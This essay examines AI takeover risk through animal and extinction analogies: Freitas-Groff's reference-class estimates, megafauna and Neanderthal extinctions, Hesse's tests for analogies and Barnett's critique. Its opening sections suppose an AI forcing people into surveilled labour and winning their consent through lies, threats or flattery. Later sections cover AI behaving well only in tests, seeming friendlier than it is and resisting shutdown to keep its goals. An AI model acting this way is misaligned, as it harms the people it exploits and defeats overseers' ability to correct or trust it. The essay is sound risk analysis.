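An AI agent would treat people as farmers treat chickens only if it wanted something from them that a machine couldn't supply with fewer resources, and if it gained more by forcing them to provide it than by paying them. Suppose a willing person's daily work is worth 100 units to the agent and the person asks for a wage of 60. A person working under threat produces only 80, and the agent spends 20 on food and shelter and 30 on guarding them. A machine could do the willing person's work, but building and running it would take 80 units a day. The agent would therefore gain 40 units a day by paying the person, 30 by using force and 20 by using the machine.

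| Change to the example | Gain from paying | Gain from forcing | Gain from a machine | Best for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 20 | Pay people |
| Guarding falls to 10 | 40 | 50 | 20 | Force people |
| Guarding falls to 10 and the wage to 25 | 75 | 50 | 20 | Pay people |
| Guarding falls to 10 and the machine to 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Use the machine |

The case in the second row is a real danger because AI could make guarding much cheaper. A human overseer can watch only a few workers at a time, while an AI could watch every worker all day through cameras and phones. If surveillance improved faster than robots did, forced labour might be the agent's best choice for a time.

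In the third row, the agent goes back to paying people because they have become desperate enough to accept 25 units, just above the 20 they need for food and shelter. This is trade in the sense that both sides agree to it, but it is also exploitation if people accept the wage only because the agent has taken away their alternatives.

In the last row, the forced labour ends, and the agent no longer has a reason to feed anyone. Exploitation for labour would therefore probably be temporary, as it was for horses. It could still last a long time by human standards if robots were hard to build.

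Force also works better for jobs that are easy to check. An overseer can easily tell whether someone has carried a load of bricks, but much less easily whether an engineer has really tried to find a fault. Jobs that are easy to check are often easy to automate too, so the human skills an AI needed for longest might be the ones people supply best when they are willing. That would give the AI a reason to pay people rather than force them. This protection would weaken if the AI became good enough at engineering to judge the engineer's work.

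Brennan-Marquez gives an example of work that an AI might leave to people. If it wanted a rare orchid, it could build many robots to search the world, or find the plants itself and hire people to collect them. He also suggests that people might train robots, or teach an AI about emotion and taste. Training robots is useful work, but it brings the end of the job closer, as he recognises when he compares the trainers to people who now train their own replacements.

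An agent would have less use for human bodies than people have for the bodies of cattle. People keep so many cattle mainly because they eat meat, which laboratories can't yet grow as cheaply as a cow can. An AI doesn't eat, and it has no obvious need that would play the same role. People would also be a poor source of power, despite the premise of the film *The Matrix*, because a body gives off no more energy than it takes in as food, and the agent could burn the food instead. The agent might want people for medical or psychological experiments, but those would probably require far fewer than eight billion. This makes factory farming of humans less likely, but it also removes a reason to keep large numbers of people alive.

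Human consent might stay valuable to an AI for longer than human labour. While human law still works, a machine can't vote, and a company needs people to sign its contracts and approve its power stations. An AI that needed votes, signatures or approvals could pay for them honestly. It could also get them through lies, threats or flattery, which might use far fewer of its resources. People in this position might live comfortably and never realise that the AI was exploiting them. Their consent would lose its value once the AI could ignore the law.

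Exploitation would last longest under an agent that wanted something only people could supply. Suppose training led a future agent to value the approval of living people for its own sake. A machine that imitated approval wouldn't satisfy it, so it would have a permanent reason to keep people, perhaps in enormous numbers. It would have no reason to give them good lives unless this made them more approving. Breeders have produced chickens that grow too fast to stand comfortably, and such an agent might similarly breed people to approve of everything it did.

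## What counts of past extinctions say

Bees, horses and chickens illustrate what a stronger species may do with a weaker one, but they don't show how likely each outcome is. Brennan-Marquez and Freitas-Groff have both tried to estimate this from past cases. Brennan-Marquez concludes that a catastrophe is unlikely, while Freitas-Groff arrives at a range wide enough to include many people's conflicting estimates.

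### Counting every relation

Brennan-Marquez's claim that catastrophes make up a small share of relations between species depends on what he counts. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, he points out that the ocean species people avoid or ignore far outnumber all the mammal species people have ever encountered.

Most marine and mammal species have survived, but that would be true whatever people had done to mammals. Biologists have described roughly 240,000 marine species and 6,500 mammals. If people had exterminated every mammal species except our own, about 97% of the species in the two groups combined would still have survived. Because the overall share changes so little even in the worst case for mammals, it is not much use for estimating risk.

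The result is very different for large land animals, which people hunted. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, list 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing at least a tonne that lived during roughly the last 129,000 years. Only 11 survived to AD 1000, and the other 46 (81%) died out. They conclude that humans were the main cause. A list of the species that people live alongside today would omit those 46.

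Both counts are accurate, but they measure different things. The ocean count gives the fate of a species picked almost at random, and most such species have never had anything to do with people. AI will have far more contact with people, who build it, share power grids with it and can switch it off. Brennan-Marquez also cites rival gangs and competing companies, which come into contact and rarely wipe each other out, but they are usually close enough in strength to do each other serious harm.

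### How Freitas-Groff chose his cases

Freitas-Groff made a more systematic attempt in 2023. He collected reference classes, which are sets of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of a new one. They fall into six groups:

- species that were much more intelligent than those before them, or that brought new abilities to a region
- known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons
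- governments and companies, which combine many human minds
- earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening or transformative
- AI systems built so far
- defects in products such as cars, medicines and meat

He used each group to estimate the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. He gave the most weight to the species group, followed by the known extinction threats, because he found the others much less informative. He calls the work rough and published the spreadsheet so that readers could try other weights.

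He also had to decide how fast AI would act. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world, so an AI that moved at the same pace would do almost nothing in its first fifty years. He estimated that if its effects depended instead on how much computation it had done, it could match the whole human record within fifty years. His fifty-year figures mix these two assumptions.

### One set of extinctions, six answers

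The highest extinction estimates are for megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. Palaeontologists often set the minimum weight at about 45 kilograms. Freitas-Groff estimates that 50% of megafauna species died out after humans arrived, and 67% of genera, which are groups of closely related species.

He then considers counting other primates as cases too. Other great apes also have large frontal lobes and use tools, but as far as he knows, none has caused an extinction. If all eight living species of great ape, including humans, count as cases of a newly intelligent species, the average share of megafauna lost per case is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. If all 450 or so primate species count, it is about 0.11%.

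| Newly intelligent cases | Share of megafauna species lost per species | Share of megafauna genera lost per genus |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| Primates (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The highest figure is about 600 times the lowest, although all six are based on the same extinctions. The figures also depend on how biologists classify apes. In 2017 researchers recognised the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra as a separate species, which raised the number of great ape species from seven to eight. By this method, that would have cut the estimate from 7.1% to 6.25%, although nothing about AI had changed.

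One reason to include the other apes is that intelligence alone may not give a species power over others. Freitas-Groff quotes Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith adds that people can debate whether intelligence, even combined with culture and technology, best explains human control over other species.

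The divided figures therefore combine the chance that an intelligent newcomer becomes as powerful as humans did with the share of other species it then destroys. For an agent that is already far more powerful than people, only that share matters, so the undivided 50% is the better starting point. But that 50% comes from a single case, the spread of humans across the world, and it doesn't show what a different newcomer would have done.

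Freitas-Groff also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each introduced predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it. This fits the case of Guam, where the snakes had other food. Islands often have several introduced predators, so the total effect can be much larger. These figures are still far below those for megafauna.

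### From many estimates to one range

The species group's estimates for the first fifty years range from 0% to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, and their geometric mean is 0.524%, less than a tenth as much.

The two means can differ so much because the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while a very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down a long way. For example, if one estimate is 50% and another is 0.1%, their arithmetic mean is about 25%. To find the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff's method turns them into odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 999, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root, which gives about 1 to 32, or 3%.

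The arithmetic mean seems easier to defend here. Someone who gives 50% and 0.1% each an even chance of being right should put the risk at about 25%. The geometric mean makes more sense when several forecasters have judged the same evidence and differ because of random error, but Freitas-Groff's figures differ mainly because each is based on a different choice of relevant past cases.

His fifty-year averages for extinction across all the groups are 3.75% and 0.032%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2070, he reports an overall range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with a mean of roughly 0.03% to 4%. The known threats lower the average because their arithmetic mean is only 0.005%. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most reference classes don't support a chance of extinction above one half.

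Earlier inventions give a higher figure, 3.94%, although none of them has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption about an unknown probability and updates it for each invention that didn't cause extinction. After n such inventions, the estimate is 1/(2n + 2). He gets 5% when he counts nine broad categories of invention and 0.6% when he counts 81 individual inventions. The count of past human extinctions also had to be zero, because an extinction would have left nobody to count it.

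The fifty years in his method begin when superhuman AI arrives, so they would end in 2070 only if it had arrived in 2020. A later arrival leaves less time before 2070, which lowers the risk by that date but not in the longer run.

### Figures that don't match

Freitas-Groff's summary and his detailed section on species give different results for what should be the same calculation:

| Extinction estimate from the species group | Summary | Detailed section |
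|---|---|---|
| First fifty years, arithmetic mean | 6.69% | 8.24% |
| First fifty years, geometric mean | 0.524% | 0.907% |
| Whole lifetime, arithmetic mean | 8.91% | 11.0% |
| Whole lifetime, geometric mean | 1.19% | 1.94% |

Both arithmetic means are about 23% higher in the detailed section, so he probably changed some weights or entries in one place but not the other. This affects his conclusion only slightly. If the species group had half the total weight, using 8.24% would raise the overall average from 3.75% to about 4.5%.

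The group for current AI systems has a geometric mean of 0.139% and a maximum of 0.104%, which is impossible, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The maximum looks like the ten-year figure, copied into the fifty-year table by mistake. Multiplying it by five gives 0.52%, which is above the mean. Neither number deserves much trust, because Freitas-Groff extrapolated from a few deaths in a database of AI incidents to the death of eight billion people, and he warns that none of the curves he tried fitted the data.

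A more important error affects his estimate of how much of the economy AI will run. He gives an average of 30.5% after fifty years, but the lowest of the seven figures he lists is 52.2%, so their average must be above 52.2%.

### Losing control without dying out

Freitas-Groff was most surprised that AI control over resources came out much more likely than extinction. He estimates that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. He explains that humans and their organisations have taken over a huge share of the world's resources, and that inventions have often transformed society but never ended it.

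The species group on its own doesn't show this pattern. For the first fifty years, its arithmetic mean is 5.99% for control of resources, slightly below the 6.69% for extinction. Its geometric mean is 0.014% for control and 0.524% for extinction. Over a species' whole lifetime, the arithmetic mean for control is 12.0%, slightly higher than for extinction.

The large gap therefore comes mainly from governments, companies, automation and past inventions, where the measures are looser. For example, one figure for governments is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some country, but a country doesn't control everything its citizens own. Freitas-Groff also counts an economy that AI runs in people's interests as AI control, and he acknowledges that takeover in his sense could increase human potential.

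The large mammals that didn't go extinct are better evidence that a weaker population can survive and still lose a great deal. Svenning and colleagues cite a genetic study of 139 such species. More than 90% had declined severely in prehistoric times, and none had clearly increased.

### What killed the megafauna

The 50% figure is relevant to AI only if humans caused the extinctions. The main alternative explanation is climate change, since many of the species disappeared during or after the last ice age.

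Svenning and colleagues make a strong case against climate as the main cause. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe but didn't cause similar losses of large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. The losses also happened at different times in different places. Most of Australia's came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's giant birds died out about 600 years ago. Where no earlier kind of human had lived, the well-dated extinctions came around or after the arrival of modern humans.

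Archaeologists still disagree about how much people hunted the largest animals. Clovis people lived in North America about 13,000 years ago and made distinctive stone spear points. Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* (2026) describes a study of the 15 well-documented sites where these points lie with the remains of mammoths or their relatives. The archaeologist Metin Eren and his co-authors think Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged the animals, but that nobody can yet tell which they did at any one site. Eren concludes that there is no definitive evidence that humans helped wipe out these animals in North America.

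A study by the archaeologist Ben Potter and colleagues, published the same summer, supports the opposite view. It found that early Native Americans specialised in hunting the largest animals, from Alaska to South America, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths* (2026) notes that Potter and his colleagues only speculate that this hunting contributed to the extinctions.

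Direct evidence is thinner still in Australia, which lost all its land animals over 50 kilograms. Archaeologists have found no kill sites there. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) re-examined a cut kangaroo bone that researchers had taken as a sign of butchery, and found that the bone was probably already dry or fossilised when someone cut it. Computer models haven't settled the cause of the extinctions either. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) cites two sophisticated studies, one attributing them to climate and the other to humans. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) adds that researchers have few direct estimates of when each species died out.

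These doubts are stronger about particular sites than about the overall pattern of large animals disappearing after people arrived, in many climates and over many thousands of years. If humans caused only half of the losses, Freitas-Groff's 50% figure would fall to 25%, a small change compared with the 600-fold difference that comes from deciding which apes to count.

The extinctions could also have been slow and unintended. Svenning and colleagues reject a rapid slaughter across whole continents, and kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can wipe them out. If a population could grow by 2% a year and hunters killed 3%, it would halve about every 70 years, and no hunter would see much change from one season to the next.

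The record also casts doubt on Brennan-Marquez's view that greater ability should leave the mix of outcomes unchanged. Earlier kinds of human also hunted large animals skillfully, but severe worldwide losses came only with the spread of modern humans. Svenning and colleagues suggest that growing populations and better technology explain the difference.

### Sudden and gradual arrivals

Freitas-Groff estimates that people probably eliminated 62–80% of the large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% of those in Eurasia and Africa. He compares this with the worry that AI might improve too fast for people to adapt. He says sudden arrival made extinction four to six times as likely, though the ranges he gives imply a figure anywhere from about two to seven times.

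A slower arrival may have given African and Asian animals time to evolve defences against human hunters. But Svenning and colleagues mention that early humans may instead have already killed off the most vulnerable species there. In that case, the slower arrival made the losses happen earlier rather than preventing them, and the comparison is less reassuring about gradual progress in AI. SciTechDaily's *Africa’s Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026) reports that the decline in Africa began long before humans could have hunted these animals, which would mean humans did not cause the earliest losses.

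Large animals have also recovered where people wanted them back or at least tolerated them. Since the early 1960s, the number of European bison has grown by more than 16,000% and the number of wolves in Europe by more than 1,800%. People were much more capable by then than when they hunted mammoths, so the recovery depended on what they wanted. Freitas-Groff projects that 15.9% of mammal species will be extinct within a century, based on how threatened they are now. The recovery of bison and wolves shows why that projection could prove too high.

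### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals may be a closer match than mammoths for people facing AI, because they made their living in much the same way as modern humans and hunted many of the same animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe.

Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared. Modern humans may have hunted more efficiently or had larger social networks. Neanderthals were also few in number, often inbred and exposed to sharp swings in climate. A small population can disappear if migrants from a larger, equally capable one keep arriving and interbreeding with it. Most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so modern humans absorbed at least some of them.

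The Neanderthal extinction is as hard to turn into a probability as the megafauna extinctions. Freitas-Groff's study includes it only under natural risks, where a species that lasted about 200,000 years implies a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, or 0.025% over fifty years. If modern humans caused the extinction, it should instead be counted as a single case in which a more capable species arrived and the less capable one died out.

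Another method is to count the whole human genus. If it had about 18 species and modern humans eliminated only the Neanderthals, the rate is 5.6%. But most of those species died out long before modern humans could have met them. None of the other human groups that probably did meet modern humans, including the Neanderthals and the Denisovans of Asia, survives as a separate population. Counting only those groups makes the rate 100%, although nobody knows how many of them modern humans displaced, rather than absorbed or never harmed.

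Populations that were absorbed into others complicate any such count. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of minority languages as a measure of extinction, but decided against it because their speakers had often assimilated into larger societies. By the same reasoning, the Neanderthals went only partly extinct, because they interbred with modern humans. People and AI can't interbreed, so humanity could not partly survive in that way.

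### Choosing between rival classes

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can always find another class that favours its view. If one side cites mammoths, the other can cite plankton. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also complained that people appeal to past cases to end a discussion. Freitas-Groff agrees that base rates should begin the discussion, and he recommends adjusting them to account for other arguments.

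He doesn't think the objection is fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results shows what range is reasonable. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker, because the spread depends on which classes he thought of and how finely he divided them. Adding a dozen more kinds of natural disaster would lower his averages, even though we would have learned nothing about AI.

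His best reply is that the exercise shows which reference class a person has to rely on to reach a given estimate. Of the classes he examined, only the human effect on megafauna gives a chance of extinction well above 10%. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone must either treat that case as the closest match or have reasons that don't come from base rates. Someone who relies on ocean species has to explain why people would have as little contact with AI as most sea creatures have with people.

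It would help to agree on what makes two cases alike before looking at the numbers. Separating island predators from plant-eaters was useful because the two groups had a known reason to affect birds differently. For AI, the relevant conditions include whether the stronger side needs the weaker, competes with it for resources or cares about it. But each added condition leaves fewer cases, and the newcomers in those cases would all be less capable than the AI.

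Freitas-Groff notes that humans are both the exception among intelligent species and the most intelligent of them, so a superintelligence might be even more dangerous to people than people were to megafauna. Carlsmith, like Bostrom, points out that people have some control over how a superintelligence turns out, which could lower the risk.

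## How far an ecological analogy can count as evidence

Freitas-Groff had to decide which past cases were similar enough to AI to count. People who argue from a single comparison, such as one with gorillas or ants, face the same problem, and they have no other cases to offset a bad choice. Philosophers of science have developed tests for judging such comparisons, mostly using examples from physics and medicine, and these tests also work for ecology.

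### What makes an analogy a good argument

In an argument from analogy, we conclude that one thing (the target) probably has a feature because another thing (the source) has it and the two are alike in other known ways. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life. He pointed out that, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons.

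Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge Reid's argument. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they share another is 90%. But nobody can say how many properties a planet has, and the person making the argument chooses which ones to list. Someone could list dozens of ways in which AI resembles a dog, or dozens in which it resembles a tiger.

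The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966, with two conditions. First, the known similarities must have a causal link, in the source, to the feature being inferred in the target. Reid's list does badly on this condition, because a planet can orbit the sun and turn on its axis without producing life. Second, the target must not differ from the source in an essential way that breaks the link. Physicists once explained the flow of heat by comparing it to a fluid. The amount of fluid in a closed system stays the same, and Hesse thinks the comparison became unacceptable once physicists found that this isn't true of heat.

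Bartha finds Hesse's conditions slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Sharp points attract electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the attraction to points, but his argument was still good. Bartha therefore requires only a clear connection of some kind in the source and no critical difference in the target. In ecology the connection is nearly always causal, so Hesse's conditions are adequate for most ecological comparisons with AI.

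A closer resemblance can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when Mars was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life there today.

Even a good analogy usually shows only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which he had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people proved him right. The analogy gave him a reason to run the tests, which then provided the evidence for his conclusion. In some fields researchers can't run the decisive test. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility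 in the Sciences* notes that in archaeology and evolutionary biology, an analogy is often the strongest support a theory can get. The same is largely true, for now, of theories about an AI far more capable than people.

### Five comparisons put to the test

The table applies Hesse's test to the comparisons that writers on AI use most.

| Comparison | What people infer | Cause in the original case | Does it hold for AI? |
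|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | The weaker side's fate will depend on the stronger side | Humans became far more powerful, through technology and shared knowledge as well as intelligence | Yes, if AI becomes that much more powerful than people, but people can influence whether it does |
| Predators | The stronger side will spare what it needs | Hungry predators die or stop breeding, and the last prey are hard to find | Only while AI needs many people and would soon suffer without them |
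| Invasive species | The newcomer will drive out the natives | The newcomer eats the natives or uses up what they live on | Only if AI attacks people, or expands on Earth and leaves them too little land and energy |
| Livestock | The stronger side will keep the weaker in large numbers and treat it badly | People want meat, milk and eggs, and the animals can't leave | Probably not for people's bodies, but possibly for their labour or approval |
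| Ants | The stronger side won't bother to trade | Ants can't understand an offer or follow instructions | No, because people can talk to AI |

Most of these comparisons hold only under some condition, and the condition is more useful than the comparison. After working through the predator row, for example, a reader can move from lynxes to asking how many people an AI would need, and for how long.

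The ant comparison fails, but its conclusion could still be true for a different reason. For example, an AI might have machines that do every human job with fewer resources.

Hesse's test also applies to reassuring comparisons. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Brennan-Marquez claims that the odds of catastrophe should be no different with AI, but he skips the first half of the test, which is to identify what kept the weaker side alive in each case. Without that, no one can check whether people would have the same protection.

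### The second species argument

The second species argument generalizes the gorilla comparison. In Carlsmith's short version, advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that's scary. He often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he says it is very far from airtight.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out a longer version of the argument. In this version, humans get their way in conflicts with other animals, for example over land, because humans have superior cognitive abilities. AI will have better abilities still, the argument goes, so people will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

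The first step is doubtful because intelligence often brings no such power. Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, and AI Impacts gives the similar example of elephants and moths. Human power also depends on knowledge accumulated over many generations. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

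The example of the mice offers only mild reassurance that a highly intelligent AI might not be powerful. Unlike chimpanzees, which can't read a chemistry textbook, AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of the accumulated knowledge that made humans powerful. Many copies can also work together as a company's staff do. At first they would mainly lack factories, robots and legal authority. The example is therefore a good reason to ask what an AI can do, as well as how intelligent it is.

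The claim that the future would lose most of its value needs separate support. The animal cases show that a weaker species can lose control, but what happens then depends on what the stronger one wants. Carlsmith's main reservation, like Bostrom's, is that people can shape AI in a way that apes never shaped humans. He says that whether people will have enough control is a further question.

Carlsmith doesn't base his estimate of the risk on the comparison. His report argues in six steps that by 2070:

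1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power and do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage.
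5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He put the chance that all six steps hold at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to above 10% in 2022. A critic can say which step is wrong and by how much, which isn't possible with a claim like "that's scary".

### Barnett's case against analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) objects that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments. He lists ten analogies from well-known writers and researchers. For example, Russell compares building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, Hinton compares it to nuclear weapons, and Carlsmith compares it to an engineered virus. Barnett thinks people learn almost nothing from such comparisons about how real AI systems will behave, but come away feeling that they have a specific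 and credible model of one.

Barnett also argues that people choose analogies that suit their conclusions. Cotra once compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul their owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows how an AI could turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but he sees no strong reason to think it is a better model of AI than the dog.

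His second example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, yet modern people use contraception. Soares and others infer that an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to what a person learns within one lifetime. He cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that ancient and modern people are different individuals who learned in different surroundings. Pope thinks comparing them is like comparing two systems trained on different data, and doesn't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new setting.

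Barnett thinks analogies can help explain a new idea or convey how someone pictures it, but that they make bad arguments when used in those ways. He thinks they can also serve as examples in a reference class, but then a careful person has to look for all the relevant examples, not just those that support the preferred point. The philosopher Pietsch makes a similar distinction in *A causal approach to analogy*, between analogies that predict something and those that help people form concepts.

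Barnett is right about how people often use these comparisons. A writer who compares AI to a tiger cub usually frightens the reader before giving any reason to think the two are alike.

### Replies to Barnett

In a reply below the essay, David Manheim complained that Barnett offered no better method for thinking about systems that don't exist yet. Barnett expected AIs to be born into human society, share human concepts and befriend hundreds of millions of people, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim thought this was another appeal to intuition, with the reasoning harder to see. Another reader said that Barnett's description makes AIs sound like children, and that being everywhere and making friends would sound alarming if the description had begun with aliens whose goals nobody understood. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage a picture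 and not an argument.

Chris Leong suggested that anyone who uses an analogy should also offer a plausible competing one and explain where AI falls between the two. This works well with Barnett's example. Golden retrievers are gentle because people bred dogs for gentleness over thousands of years, while a pet chimpanzee comes from wild stock and has only had a kind upbringing. Which animal is the better comparison therefore depends on whether training changes an AI's basic inclinations, as breeding does, or only its habits. Researchers can study that question without relying on either analogy.

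Analogies can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Gause's *Didinium* destroyed the prey it depended on, so it is false that no population ever does this. People have wiped out species by clearing land, so harm on a huge scale doesn't require hatred. One case is enough to disprove a general rule, but it can't show that the same thing is likely to happen with AI.

Researchers can also use an analogy to find possible causes to examine in a model. Lo and Zhao, for example, turned Butler's remark about livestock into equations 163 years after he made it.

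An analogy is generally weaker evidence than a reference class or a model, as one reader of Barnett's essay proposed. Anyone using a reference class at least has to include cases that point the other way. A model's assumptions are explicit, so anyone can change one and see how the result changes. But a model built on a false assumption can be worse than a good comparison, as the Lotka–Volterra equations were when they implied that a predator fully dependent on its prey could never eat all of it.

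Analogies also tend to persuade people more than they should because the facts in them are usually already known. Nearly everyone knows that gorillas depend on people's choices, so someone who hears the comparison may notice a connection they had missed but learns no new fact about gorillas or AI. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory of how evidence should change a probability has trouble giving analogies any role except in deciding how seriously to take an idea at the start.

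Several analogies with the same conclusion make a stronger case than one, but only if they are independent. The declines of gorillas, mammoths and Neanderthals all resulted from modern humans becoming powerful, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

### Four ways AI differs from an animal

**People make AI.** Companies choose what to train it on, which behaviour to reward and when to stop using a model. This is the most hopeful difference, but "design" suggests more control than they have. In an interview that Barnett quotes, Cotra contrasts AI with Google Maps, whose programmers decided what it should do and wrote code to make it do that. AI developers instead reward the results they want, and training finds some way to produce them.

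An AI learns from human writing, so it can understand what people value far better than a bear or a snake could. But it may understand these values without caring about them, and the writing includes plenty of conquest and fraud as well as kindness. Learning from human writing also makes an AI's manner a poor guide to its aims. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears for thirteen summers and told them he loved them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks the danger with AI is the reverse, because the AI will be wearing a human costume. Developers train it to seem human, and it may have its own reasons to appear friendlier than it is.

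**An AI agent can communicate and plan.** Most ecological limits on harm work without foresight, and an agent that plans could get around them or choose to do less harm than they allow. People can plan too, which makes them less like gorillas than the comparison suggests. Unlike gorillas, they can read about what happened to other apes and organise a response. But planning gives people no advantage over an AI that plans better. AI Impacts quotes Bostrom asking why the chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch, and answering that humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

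People can copy an AI agent, and it may learn to copy itself. Fast copying makes the comparison with invasive species more worrying, but it also helps developers. Unlike animal breeders, they can test copies of the same model in thousands of situations before releasing it, and discard the model if some copies behave badly. But if the model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence. Copying may also make shutdown less threatening to an AI, if it cares only that some copy of it survives to pursue its goal.

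These differences make some comparisons more worrying and others less so. Whether AI is more like an animal or a tool depends on which cause matters, so that comparison cannot settle the question. Hesse's critics likewise said of her second condition that a difference essential to one argument can be irrelevant to another.

### Whether AI would want to dominate

A common objection to all animal comparisons is that AI, unlike animals, didn't evolve. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that natural selection tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive because their ancestors had to compete. Intelligence alone doesn't give a creature any particular goal, and equally intelligent beings might want different things or nothing at all. So people who expect AI to seize power may be projecting their own evolved urges onto it.

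The essay argues that domestication, which it defines as human control over an animal's reproduction, is a better comparison. Most dogs are friendly because people stopped aggressive ones from breeding. Companies likewise decide which models to develop and release, and customers want models that are safe and cooperative. The essay acknowledges that domestication has been imperfect, since dogs still bite and pigs and cattle resist slaughter. It argues for AI that would never resist being switched off, much like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten.

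This comparison does fairly well on Hesse's test, because it is based on a real cause that is mostly present today, but it has two weaknesses. First, breeders can select only for what they can observe, so removing visibly bad behaviour may leave an AI that behaves badly only when nobody is looking. Second, the result depends on what the breeders want. The essay mentions that people bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals, and an army might want an aggressive AI.

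The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more fundamental reply in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued, as Bengio and colleagues later did, that subgoals such as self-preservation serve almost any goal, so an agent needs no evolved urge to dominate. Even a robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off. Carlsmith's report relies on the same idea, and contrasts a misaligned AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

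Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on any analogy, so pointing out that AI didn't evolve doesn't refute it. But the reason it gives an agent to seek power may be weak. A chess robot that cares only about today's game, or expects to fail, has little reason to resist human control. The argument is strongest for agents with ambitious, long-term goals. In those agents, an aversion to harming people would also have to withstand the most temptation.

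Another reply is that AI is evolving after all, as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. As Human Progress summarises it, companies and armed forces compete to build the best systems, and this competition amounts to natural selection, which will make AI systems selfish. The Human Progress essay accepts that selection can act on software as well as on living things, but argues that people still do the selecting.

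Müller and colleagues argue that this could soon change. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may emerge from current trends. HUN-REN reports that their examples, from living things and computer simulations, show how readily evolution produces selfish behaviour. Such an AI wouldn't have to be especially intelligent to do harm. Viruses have no intelligence, yet they evolve to evade people's defences every year.

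The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a reply to Müller and colleagues, accepts that AI evolving without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry's published reply to them is subtitled "Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", according to the blog *Prior Probability*. They disagree mainly about how close AI is to escaping human control over its copying. That is a better question than whether AI is like a wolf or a dog, because people can look for signs that systems copy themselves without permission, that the copies vary, and that no one can still stop the ones that spread.

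### Dismissing every precedent

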